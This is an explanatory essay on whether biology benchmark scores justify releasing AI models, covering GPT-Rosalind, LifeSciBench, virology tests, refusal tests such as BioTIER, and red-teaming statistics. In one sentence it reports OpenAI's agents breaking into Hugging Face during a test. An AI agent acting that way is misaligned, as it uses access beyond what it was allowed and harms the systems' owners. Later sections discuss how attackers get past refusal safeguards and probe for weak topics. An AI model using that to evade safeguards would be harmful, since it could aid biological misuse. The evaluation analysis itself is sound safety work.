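# Can benchmark scores show that an AI system is ready for use in biology?

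## What is being released, and what "ready" means

AI companies test their models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and publish the scores when they release a model. A good part of this testing covers biology. Drug companies and research institutes pay for models that can help with laboratory science, so developers want to show that theirs can. Developers and governments also worry that a model with enough biological skill could help somebody make a weapon. People sometimes treat a good biology score as grounds for release, which raises the question of whether a company may release a model that scores well to biologists, or to everyone.

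OpenAI had to make this choice in October 2026, when it published its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). A system card describes how a developer tested a model and what protections it put in place. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the new model scored 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0% for the previous version. In medicinal chemistry, which turns molecules into drugs, the score rose from 28.9% to 49.6%. These are OpenAI's own results. OpenAI then released the model only to organisations it approves.

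GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship. OpenAI did not train the model further, but changed which questions it will answer and who may use it. The two products are for different groups of people, and a score for the weights alone cannot show which group should get which product.

### The kinds of system

A general chat model such as GPT-6 Astra or Anthropic's Claude learns mainly from text and answers in ordinary language. Biologists use them to search the literature, analyse data and work out why an experiment failed, though the models are not built specifically for biology. The developer usually runs the model on its own computers, so it can monitor how customers use it and close accounts.

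Life-science models start from a chat model. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes how the company trained its general model, GPT-5.5, further on life-science data and trained it not to refuse sophisticated biology questions. For the next version, GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI skipped the extra training. So a model labeled "life-science" may have learned more biology, or it may only be allowed to answer more questions.

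Unlike chat models, biological design models work on sequences and structures rather than prose. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) lists their main uses as predicting the shape of a protein (as AlphaFold does), designing new proteins, and predicting how changes to DNA affect an organism. Researchers have published several leading design tools openly. Once anyone can download a model and run it on their own machine, its developer can no longer refuse requests or withdraw access, so release is much harder to reverse.

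Agents are models that act in several steps without waiting for a person at each one. An agent may write and run code, query a database, or operate a design model. OpenAI pairs GPT-Rosalind with a workbench for running specialised tools, as it describes in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*. Some agents also operate physical equipment. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues mention cloud laboratories, where researchers pay to use automated machines remotely, and chat models that can direct laboratory robots. When they wrote, with GPT-4o as their example of a recent chat model, they knew of no study that had measured how combining a chat model, a design model and a robot changes the risk.

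The boundaries between these kinds are weakening. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general models can design new protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code. An internal research model matched or beat specialised models on many of the design tasks, and in laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of attaching to five different targets. Specialised models still helped to supply sequences and pick the candidates for those tests, and the general models remained clearly weak at predicting complete protein structures. Although these are a developer's reports on its own product, it is no longer safe to assume that a chat model only talks about biology while another tool does the designing.

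A release also includes the tools and settings used with the model, and these affect its scores. On the day it launched GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI corrected a biology result for GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%, Infobae reports, because the evaluator had left web search on for Astra and off for the models in the comparison. The genomics score for GPT-Rosalind-6 came from a different configuration than the one customers use. The correction was small, but readers need to know which system produced a score before they can judge whether that system is ready.

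### Ready for whom, and for what

A system is ready for deployment when there are sufficient grounds to release it to particular users, for particular uses, under particular safeguards. A safeguard is anything that limits harmful use, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, or checking who gets access. Readiness therefore depends on the system, users, uses, and safeguards together, not on the model alone.

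Developers have begun to describe their decisions in similar terms. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that at each stage it asks whether the combined protections are sufficient "for the model's capabilities and access". Access matters because the same protections may be enough for a hundred known laboratories but not for millions of strangers.

Under trusted access, a developer releases a model only to users whose identity, purpose and controls it has checked. For example, a vaccine institute that wants to use GPT-Rosalind-6 to help with a failed experiment on a virus must show OpenAI that it has a legitimate mission, a credible use, proper governance and control over who logs in. If it isn't a government body, it also goes through business verification. Its qualified staff must review the model's output before it informs an experiment or a publication. If the model gives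 a detailed answer about the virus, OpenAI knows which organisation received it, and the people reading it already work under biosafety rules.

If OpenAI offered the same product to anyone with an email address, the weights and scores would be unchanged, and most of the people asking for it would be students or the curious. But the checks on identity and purpose would be gone. OpenAI called trusted access the primary safeguard for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and chose not to run the automated monitors that it uses on its widely available models to block unsafe answers in real time. Giving a vetted institute a product with fewer refusals and no live blocking can be reasonable, but releasing it to the public would be reckless.

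The public version also has a drawback for the institute. Infobae reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of a set of questions about knowledge relevant to biological risk, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. OpenAI and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific wrote those questions to cover dangerous topics, so Astra would presumably refuse a smaller share of an ordinary laboratory's requests. But a vaccine group works closer to those topics than most people do, so Astra may be less ready for its purposes than GPT-Rosalind-6.

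A product can also be ready for some uses and not others. Anthropic's leading model, Fable, passes most requests about biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, which the company considers safer for those subjects, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a report from the Financial Times. In effect, the company judged Fable ready for the public in other fields but not in these. The users can also change while everything else stays the same. During 2026 OpenAI extended GPT-Rosalind to biodefence developers and United States government partners (OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*), then to eligible organisations worldwide (OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026)), then to academic laboratories. Each extension needed its own justification, because a university group and a large drug company do not control their logins equally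 well.

### Reliable enough, and contained

A company that calls a system ready is claiming that the system is reliable enough for its users' legitimate work and that its potential for misuse is acceptably contained. A system can fail on either count. An overly cautious, error-prone model may be harmless but still waste a laboratory's money, while a highly capable one may help both researchers and people who want to cause harm.

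How reliable a system needs to be depends on what happens to its wrong answers. A score of 61.3% on scientists' tasks may be tolerable where an experienced biologist checks each result, but it would be alarming if the output went straight to a robot. OpenAI's rule that customers must apply qualified human review is therefore part of the case that the system is reliable enough, as well as a precaution.

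Misuse is a problem because so much of biology is dual-use. In the World Health Organization's wording, which Peppin and colleagues adopt, dual-use work is "intended for benefit, but might easily be misapplied to do harm". Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious activity on the company's models, told the Financial Times that the information behind a bioweapon is also behind a vaccine or an antidote. But Pannu and colleagues stress that scientists can do almost all biological research with minimal risk to society, and they want evaluators to focus on the few abilities that could contribute to a pandemic.

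Within that narrow area, OpenAI treats the ability to troubleshoot laboratory procedures as both a benefit and a risk. It reports its tests of GPT-Rosalind-5.5 under two headings, one for beneficial capabilities and one for capabilities relevant to severe harm. The first includes a test of whether the model can link changes in a real laboratory procedure to the results, for troubleshooting among other purposes. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63.2% on this test, against 55.8% for the general GPT-5.5. The second heading includes other tests of whether a model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures.

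Such a rise can matter a great deal because, as OpenAI notes in the same card, experiments have many steps and errors compound. If a project has ten steps and each succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, the whole project succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). If each step succeeds 99% of the time, the project succeeds about 90% of the time, whether it is meant to produce a vaccine or a weapon.

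But a more capable model is not automatically more dangerous. The added danger depends on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI system than with a stated alternative, usually the internet. If a determined person could find the same help with a search engine, the model has added little. Advice is also only an early step toward causing harm. Someone would still need materials, equipment and skill in the wet lab, where people work with physical biological material rather than on a computer (in silico). Peppin and colleagues emphasized these barriers and concluded that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They were judging the models of 2024, which were far less capable than current ones. Their point about the later steps still holds, although agents and remote laboratories may weaken it. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford,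 told the Financial Times in 2026 that there was still no scientific consensus on the level of risk.

Some of that uncertainty will not go away with more effort. A developer can watch chemists use a model and count how often it helps, but cannot run the matching experiment for misuse because, as Steph Guerra of the think tank RAND explained to the same newspaper, no one can test a person actually building a bioweapon. Evaluators therefore use substitutes, and question benchmarks are the cheapest to run.

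### How developers name dangerous levels of ability

Developers turn such evidence into a rule by setting capability thresholds in advance. These are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two for biology and chemistry.

A model reaches **High** if it can give novices (people with only a basic relevant technical background) meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before it releases the model outside the company, and tighter security around the model itself. A model reaches **Critical** if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat, or if, when connected to tools and equipment, it can carry out the whole process of making a threat without human intervention. OpenAI must then have safeguards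 during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and it commits to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

The High rating is based on a comparison with the tools available in 2021, so a model can still be rated High if rival AI systems already offer the same help. The framework covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that regularly ruined experiments or contributed to a small laboratory accident could therefore stay below both thresholds.

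OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026; The Next Web, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). At least the names of the framework's levels were still in use in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's system card for those two models, in which the company places both at High for biology and chemistry.

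Anthropic's policy used to name its thresholds and protections by AI Safety Level. It switched on the ASL-3 protections in 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a model would help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. Its current thresholds are CB-1, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones. CB-1 is roughly comparable to OpenAI's High, and CB-2 to Critical, but they aren't interchangeable, since OpenAI also counts a model as Critical if it can do the whole job by itself. Older statements that a model was released under ASL-3 describe the protections around it, not a measured ability like CB-1.

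Reaching a threshold obliges a developer to add protections but does not determine who gets the model. OpenAI treated both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as High in biology. It distributed GPT-5.5 broadly, blocking unsafe answers in real time, and limited GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to customers it had vetted.

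## Question benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning

Older question benchmarks in biology are mostly multiple choice. Some newer ones are reasoning benchmarks, which score a model's scientific argument and judgment as well as its final answer. LifeSciBench is a large reasoning benchmark that OpenAI published with the firm Tacit Labs in June 2026. OpenAI now reports a LifeSciBench score when it launches its main models.

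### How LifeSciBench works

Liu, Ho and colleagues argue in *LifeSciBench* that most biology tests consist of narrow factual questions, whereas real research involves messy evidence and judgment calls. They asked working scientists what they do most often and sorted the replies into seven kinds of work, such as analysing data, designing experiments and explaining results. Then 173 scientists, all with doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or drug industry, wrote 750 tasks. Of these, 53% come with material that the model has to use, such as images of gels, spreadsheets or DNA sequences.

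Each task has a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain and gives points for each item. The rubrics contain 19,020 items in total, or about 25 per task. Every task went through at least two rounds of expert review, and the reviewers wanted either an answer they could verify or agreement among at least 90% of the experts in the field.

The model receives the task, may search the web, and submits one answer. It cannot ask the scientist to clarify a vague phrase or try again after a mistake. An automated grader then scores the answer against the rubric.

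One of the published tasks concerns a possible drug for Alzheimer's disease. Researchers put human microglia (the brain's immune cells) into mice and gave the mice an antibody that blocks a protein called PILRA, and the brain inflammation went down. The model has to judge whether this is enough evidence from living animals to support the drug, and according to the rubric, it isn't. The table condenses the rubric's eleven criteria into five rows.

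| What a good answer contains | Points |
|---|---|
| The mice reproduce only part of what happens in a brain with Alzheimer's | 22 |
| The mice lack a normal immune system, so the experiment misses what PILRA does in the rest of the body | 27 |
| The experiment cannot show whether there is a dose that helps without causing harm | 9 |
| The experiment cannot show how much antibody the rest of the body would soak up before it reached the brain | 9 |
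| The verdict: this evidence is not sufficient | 5 |
| Total | 72 |

The score is the points earned divided by 72, and the pass mark is 70%, so an answer needs 51 points to pass. An answer that gives the right verdict, covers the immune system fully and raises the question of a safe dose earns 41 points (57%) and fails. An answer that leaves out both the safe dose and the antibody's route to the brain but covers everything else earns 54 points (75%) and passes. An answer that earns every point except those for the verdict would get 93%.

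This weighting makes sense if the aim is to reward reasoning, since guessing would get a yes-or-no verdict right half the time. But it also lets a model pass a task without reaching the right conclusion, or without mentioning the problem that a drug company would most want to know about.

### What the models scored

GPT-Rosalind did best of the five models that Liu and colleagues tested. It passed 36.1% of the tasks and earned an average of 57.6% of the available points per task. GPT-5.5 passed 25.7%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 23.6%, GPT-5.4 20.7% and xAI's Grok 4.3 13.0%. On 171 tasks, no model produced a passing answer.

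The mean score is much higher than the pass rate because models often complete part of a task without passing it. On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind passed less than a fifth of the time but still earned at least half the points. It might find the relevant evidence but overlook a constraint, or leave a calculation unfinished. An experienced scientist could build on such an answer, but someone less experienced might not notice that it was incomplete.

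The results also vary by type of task. GPT-Rosalind passed 45.1% of the text-only tasks, but 28.1% of those with files or web links. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) reports that it passed 57.7% of the tasks about connecting laboratory findings to patients, but only 24.0% of those that called for an exact sequence or structure, and 14.8% of those that called for a number. OpenAI points out that exact answers are easier to mark wrong, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a DNA sequence with one wrong letter can be useless in a laboratory, even if the reasoning behind it was good.

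GPT-Rosalind's lead over GPT-5.5 came mostly from explaining mechanisms, designing experiments and criticising evidence. It led by only 0.001 on criteria about constructing an exact output. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came third overall, was the sole leader on 214 tasks, and its wins were more common on some of the hard tasks involving sequences and exact outputs. A laboratory that mainly wanted help with sequence design could therefore choose the wrong model if it relied on the overall ranking.

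### One name, several scores

Two weeks before it published these results, OpenAI reported a very different LifeSciBench score, 63.4%, in the system card for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. OpenAI labels this score "pass@1", which usually means the share of tasks that a model solves on its first attempt, but does not say what counts as solving a task.

A difference between versions of GPT-Rosalind can't explain the gap, because the figures for GPT-5.5 differ even more, from 58.8% in the system card to 25.7% in the preprint. Neither document explains why. *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind*, OpenAI's announcement of the same model, describes LifeSciBench as covering six kinds of work instead of seven, so the 63.4% may come from an earlier edition of the benchmark. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

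The later LifeSciBench scores are also hard to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra* both list scores without labeling them as pass rates or mean scores, and the September page calls the question set "LifeSciBench Gold v1".

| Date (2026) | What the figure is | GPT-5.5 | Highest OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June | "pass@1", not defined | 58.8% | GPT-Rosalind-5.5: 63.4% |
| 17 June | Share of tasks passed | 25.7% | GPT-Rosalind: 36.1% |
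| 17 June | Mean score | 51.9% | GPT-Rosalind: 57.6% |
| 9 July | Not stated | 50.4% (apparently) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 59.9% |
| September | Not stated | Not listed | GPT-6 Astra: 60.3% |

The July figure for GPT-5.5 is close to its mean score in June, so the later tables may well show mean scores. If so, Astra's 60.3% means it earned about 60% of the points, and its pass rate could be much lower. Astra's score would look like a large advance if compared with GPT-Rosalind's 36.1%, but a decline if compared with the 63.4%. In a different context, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* warns that scores from earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because graders and datasets change. The safest comparisons are between models in the same table.

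### Tests of riskier knowledge

LifeSciBench is meant to measure how useful a model is to scientists. Developers have mostly relied on three other question sets to judge how dangerous a model might be.

SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). It has 322 questions, many with images, about practical work in virology laboratories, especially why an experiment has gone wrong. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material but chose to cover dual-use methods.

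SecureBio recommends a format in which the model must select all the correct statements from a list and none of the others. This is much harder to guess than ordinary multiple choice. With five statements, a model that flipped a coin for each would get the whole question right about 3% of the time (1/2⁵). Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in this format in their own specialities, according to *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI (Ho and Berg, 2025).

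When Ho and Berg wrote in June 2025, the best score was 43.8%, from OpenAI's o3. By November, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 48%, according to TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks such scores. In April 2026, SecureBio measured 52.0% for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on the full set with images. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the latest score, about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol when run without Codex, OpenAI's software for coding agents. OpenAI reported 53.7% for GPT-5.5 on unpublished virology questions that SecureBio supplied, also in the select-all format. This is close to SecureBio's 52.0%, but the questions may not be the same.

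GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both outscored every expert who took the VCT. But SecureBio notes that experts often answer only some of the questions on its tests, so expert and model scores are not always based on the same questions. On another SecureBio test, one expert outscored GPT-5.5 but answered only two questions.

LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, is a broad multiple-choice test of whether a model would make a good research assistant. The questions cover reading figures, working with DNA sequences and finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Developers have used parts of it in their risk assessments, although FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous abilities. According to Liu and colleagues, its 2026 successor, LABBench2, has open-ended answers and messier material, including patents and clinical trials.

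The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, including 1,273 on biology and 408 on chemistry. It is meant to help researchers develop ways of making a model "unlearn" such knowledge. Ho and Berg found that many of the questions read like a science quiz.

### Saturation

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. Ho and Berg looked at the biological risk tests of eight AI companies and found that LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated by mid-2025. On most of the public multiple-choice tests in biology, models scored below human experts in early 2023 and clearly above them two years later.

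The VCT was the exception, though Anthropic described it as saturated because models had passed the experts' average. Ho and Berg disagreed because the best model still got more than half of the questions wrong. They were right that models could still improve on the test, as scores have since gone up by about ten percentage points. But a model has now beaten every expert who took the test, so a higher score can't be expressed in terms of what a better virologist would know.

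How quickly a benchmark saturates also depends on its format. OpenAI rewrote 108 multiple-choice questions from ProtocolQA, the part of LAB-Bench about mistakes in protocols, as short-answer questions. GPT-5.5 scored 37.3% on this version, about a year after Ho and Berg had counted LAB-Bench as largely saturated. Stricter marking may explain some of the difference, but seeing the right answer among the options had probably helped models a lot.

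Since the review, test authors have responded with harder questions. SecureBio's World-Class Bio has 96 open-ended questions about things that only a handful of specialists know. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GeneBench-Pro* has 129 difficult problems in genomics and quantitative biology, on which GPT-5.4 scored 8.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28.7%. Models again have room to improve on these tests, but perhaps not for long if scores keep rising this quickly.

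### What the scores stand for

Saturation would matter less if a high score clearly meant that a model could do what people care about. Ho and Berg worried most about construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

They give the example of ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find artificial errors inserted into published protocols. These errors may not resemble the ones people make in a laboratory, and someone who wanted to misuse a published protocol could look up the correct version. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative because it targets practical knowledge that people rarely write down. But a written test can't show whether someone has access to a laboratory or the manual skill to do the work.

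Ho and Berg concluded that a low score is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous. The tests did not provide strong evidence that chat models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they made this possibility hard to rule out, so Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in switching on its ASL-3 protections.

OpenAI compared GPT-Rosalind-5.5 with GPT-5.5 on several tests that are all roughly about troubleshooting laboratory work, and the newer model's advantage varied from test to test. TroubleshootingBench addresses Ho and Berg's complaint about artificial errors. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves, changed any that came from publications, and described realistic mistakes in carrying them out. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 53.3% on it, well above GPT-5.5's 44.1%. It also scored higher on Labwork Bench, the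 test of real laboratory procedures whose results OpenAI lists among the model's benefits. But it did no better than GPT-5.5 on the rewritten ProtocolQA questions (36.4% against 37.3%, a difference of about one question), and slightly worse on the virology questions (51.2% against 53.7%).

If these tests all measured one general ability to troubleshoot experiments, they should rank models in roughly the same order. OpenAI says that it did not specifically train GPT-Rosalind-5.5 on virology, which would explain that result. Troubleshooting may also be a set of separate skills that depend on the field. Either way, none of these scores shows that a model is good at laboratory troubleshooting in general.

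The main evidence for LifeSciBench's validity is a review of its tasks by 453 outside experts. Almost all of them had doctorates, and they had worked in their fields for 12 years on average. When asked whether the tasks reflected realistic work, 98.3% agreed. (Liu and colleagues report that 86.8% agreed strongly, while OpenAI's web page gives that figure as 90.4%.) This is good evidence that the tasks look like real research. However, the reviewers judged the questions and not what happened when scientists used the answers, so their ratings do not show whether a laboratory would do better research with a higher-scoring model.

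OpenAI asks readers to treat a strong score on LifeSciBench as evidence of ability on realistic tasks, "not as a direct measure of downstream research impact", and says that the next step is to compare scores with studies of laboratories that use the models. Without such studies, the link between a score and better science is an assumption. It may be reasonable, but nobody knows how much a higher score reduces the number of failed experiments.

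### Why developers use them anyway

Question benchmarks are quick as well as cheap. SecureBio had access to pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 for only eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026, but it ran four sets of questions at least ten times each, as well as its tests of agents and many hours of conversation with experts. A trial with people in a laboratory would barely have started in that time. LifeSciBench would be very expensive to run without automated grading, since scoring one answer to each task means checking 19,020 criteria.

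Tests are also easy to repeat, so a developer can run them before and after each change to a model. Such comparisons showed OpenAI that GPT-Rosalind-5.5's extra training had helped with some kinds of work and not with others. Ho and Berg point out that benchmarks are the only kind of test with numbers that are easy to compare over time and between companies. Authors also usually publish some example questions, so outsiders can see what a score refers to. Ho and Berg found so little detail about many of the other risk tests companies run that they had to take the results on trust.

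The newer benchmarks also draw on knowledge that general science tests lack. An ordinary exam question would be unlikely to reveal that a model reasons well about a drug but can't extract the right number from a large data file. Knowing this would help a developer improve the model, or a laboratory decide what to use it for, more than an overall grade would.

The comparisons have gaps, partly because some models refuse to answer. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions in SecureBio's Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the questions it answered. OpenAI left Claude Fable 5 out of its July comparison on GeneBench-Pro because the model refused most of the questions. Liu and colleagues did not test any Anthropic model on LifeSciBench, so their results do not show whether GPT-Rosalind or Claude is better at biology.

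### What the scores miss about reliability

A laboratory may care most about how often a model makes serious mistakes, which an average score doesn't show. On LifeSciBench, a model that leaves out a minor detail and a model that recommends a ruinous experiment can lose the same number of points. Liu and colleagues say that rubrics can penalise bad content, but every criterion in their six published examples adds points. An answer to the Alzheimer's task could earn all 72 points and still contain a false claim that would spoil the follow-up study.

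Long answers may also have an advantage because they have more chances to mention something on the list. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* names "verbosity effects" as a weakness of standard rubric grading and as one reason that benchmark checks answers against known results instead. Liu and colleagues compared the automated grader with human experts on a sample of LifeSciBench answers, but they don't publish how often the two agreed, so it is hard to say how much of a model's score is due to the grader.

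Even with perfect grading, a benchmark can miss rare errors. If a model made no dangerous mistakes on the 750 tasks, its true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as about 0.4% (when a test of *n* tasks finds no errors, the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly 3/*n*). An institute that asked the model 10,000 questions in a year could then get about 40 dangerous answers. This estimate assumes that the institute's questions resemble those in the benchmark, which may not be true.

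Some scoring rules are designed to discard occasional mistakes. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 78.3% on its biorisk knowledge questions under a rule it labels "cons@32", which normally means grading only the most common of 32 answers to each question. This is a sensible way to find out what a model knows, but a scientist usually asks once and may get a wrong answer that the rule would have discarded.

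LifeSciBench also leaves out most of how people use these models, because it allows only a single answer. OpenAI wrote the questions to be somewhat open-ended, like a colleague's, but a colleague could ask what you meant by your answer. In practice, a scientist might notice a missing caveat and ask about it, and the model might then give a much better answer than the one that failed the benchmark. But the model might also defend its mistake, or the scientist might base three more experiments on it before anyone noticed. A single-turn score doesn't show which of these is more common.

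OpenAI designed LifeSciBench with its contractor, used it to guide the development of GPT-Rosalind, tested the models and published the results, in which its own model came first. It discloses its role, and there is no sign that it rigged the results. But a model developed using a benchmark will tend to improve on that benchmark, whether or not it improves as much at everything else. OpenAI says that it may limit the release of the tasks and rubrics, partly for biological safety. Keeping questions secret stops them from leaking into training data, but makes it difficult for anyone else to repeat the test.

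Outside testing helps with this. SecureBio chose its own methods for testing GPT-5.6 Sol, although it took suggestions from OpenAI on how to get the best performance from the model. OpenAI has given 50 unpublished GeneBench-Pro problems to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On Edison Scientific's leaderboard for biological data analysis, updated in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra came fourth, behind one model from Google and two from Anthropic. Edison's test covers a narrower kind of work than LifeSciBench, so the results don't contradict each other, but a laboratory choosing a model would want to see both.

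## Tests with harmful and disguised requests

LifeSciBench and similar benchmarks measure how well a model answers people who want to do science. But some people want help causing harm and may disguise their requests as ordinary work. Evaluators call such requests adversarial inputs. They use refusal tests to see which harmful and legitimate requests a system declines. In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and adapt to the model's replies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes red-teaming from benchmark evaluations because red-teaming focuses on how well safeguards hold up against an adversary.

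### An average and a worst case

A benchmark score is an average. If a model answers *n* ordinary tasks, and its answers have quality q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ, the score is:

S = (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) / n

The safety question is about a maximum. Let A be the set of requests that an attacker could make, and h(x) the harm that could follow from the system's response to request x. The worst harm is then:

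H = the largest h(x) for any request x in A

A system can have both a high S and a high H, because the two formulas share no terms. On a benchmark with 750 tasks, a single answer can change the average by at most 0.13 percentage points (1/750), even if that answer would help someone start an epidemic.

H is a very strict standard, since no attacker has time to try every request and one bad answer rarely gives anyone a weapon. Evaluators therefore often use weaker standards, such as how often an attacker succeeds or how long it takes. These measures still depend on what a determined attacker can get from the system, which cannot be inferred from the average scientist's experience.

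Reasoning benchmarks and safety tests use different inputs and scoring rules, and they often test different systems. A LifeSciBench score is weak evidence of how a model would respond to someone seeking harmful help, because the scientists who wrote the benchmark's tasks were not trying to get such help.

A complete and accurate answer to a harmful request would get full marks on a reasoning benchmark but the worst possible result on a safety test. SecureBio ran into this conflict with its Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, which covers practical work on pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, while a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 refused 0.1%. If refusals count as wrong answers, the more cautious models lose points. SecureBio therefore scores only the questions that a model answers, but that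 score doesn't measure caution.

The tested system may also differ from the one customers get, because developers sometimes switch off its filters for testing. SecureBio explains in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* that it asks for versions without filters or safety training because it wants to know what a model could do if someone got around the safeguards. It also asks for versions as close as possible to the released product. Both are worth testing, but a result for one may not apply to the other.

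*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* (Sudarshan and Righetti, 2026) recommends that developers report whether their safeguards are adequate separately for each major way they offer a model, rather than once per model. This matters because two versions with the same weights can refuse very different shares of risky biology questions, as GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6 Astra do.

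Resistance to attack can also change while a benchmark score stays almost the same. GPT-6 Astra scored only slightly higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on LifeSciBench. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to get around its cybersecurity safeguards, compared with 59% for Sol. Cybersecurity is a different field, and refusals are only one layer of OpenAI's protections. Still, the biology scores alone gave no reason to expect such a large improvement.

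### What a perfect result proves

Suppose evaluators send a system 300 harmful requests and it refuses all of them. By the 3/*n* rule, its true failure rate could still be about 1% at 95% confidence. That may sound low, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

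A system would have to fail on only about 0.01% of attempts to keep the chance of any failure in 100 attempts to about 1%. To show this, evaluators would need around 30,000 test requests without a failure. The biology refusal tests below contain at most a few hundred harmful requests.

Real attempts are not independent, so the 63% could be too high or too low. A system may keep refusing the same request, and a developer that notices a hundred suspicious messages from one account can close that account. However, an attacker can learn from each refusal and improve the next attempt.

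More seriously, the 1% bound holds only for requests like those in the test. The calculation treats the 300 requests as a random sample of what attackers will send, but attackers look for requests that are likely to work. If a system refuses everything except questions about one obscure topic, an attacker who discovers that topic may succeed every time, even though a test that omits it would find no failures.

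The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported in December 2025 that safeguards were improving but it had got past them in every system it tested. In October 2026, it found that one protection for openly released protein models was effective but not necessarily durable. A perfect score on a fixed list of requests therefore cannot replace testing by people who are free to choose their own requests.

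### BioTIER

SecureBio's refusal test, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), shows how misleading an average can be. Fifteen experts with doctorates wrote its 542 prompts, which fall into three groups. The first has 249 prompts about the most dangerous topics, which Marshall and colleagues want models to refuse for almost everyone. The second has 149 prompts about dual-use research, which they want models to answer for verified scientists under institutional oversight. The third has 144 harmless prompts, many of them close to risky subjects, which they think models should answer for anyone.

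Under this grouping, the right response depends on the user. A model that answered the 149 dual-use prompts would fail as a public product but might do exactly what a vetted laboratory needs.

Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers. They sent each prompt ten times, since a model may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the 398 risky prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused the most, closely followed by Anthropic's Opus models. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model from the same company, refused only 41.1%, because Anthropic had reserved its strongest protections for its most capable models.

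The four best-performing models, all from Anthropic, made 42–45% of their mistakes on a single topic, which Marshall and colleagues do not name for safety reasons. These models answered up to 83% of the prompts about it, and most of the 52 models answered every one. Sonnet 4.6's 96.4% average would therefore overstate its safety against an attacker interested in that topic.

The results also changed within weeks. Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models on 2 July 2026, using the same prompts and grading as in the first run.

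| Model | Risky prompts refused, first run (May) | Risky prompts refused, 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |

In the first run, none of Gemini's refusals came from an outside filter, but in July almost all of them did. Google had probably added or changed a filter without changing the model's name. A refusal result therefore needs a date. A developer that approved GPT-5.5 for some use based on the May figure would have been relying on an outdated figure by July.

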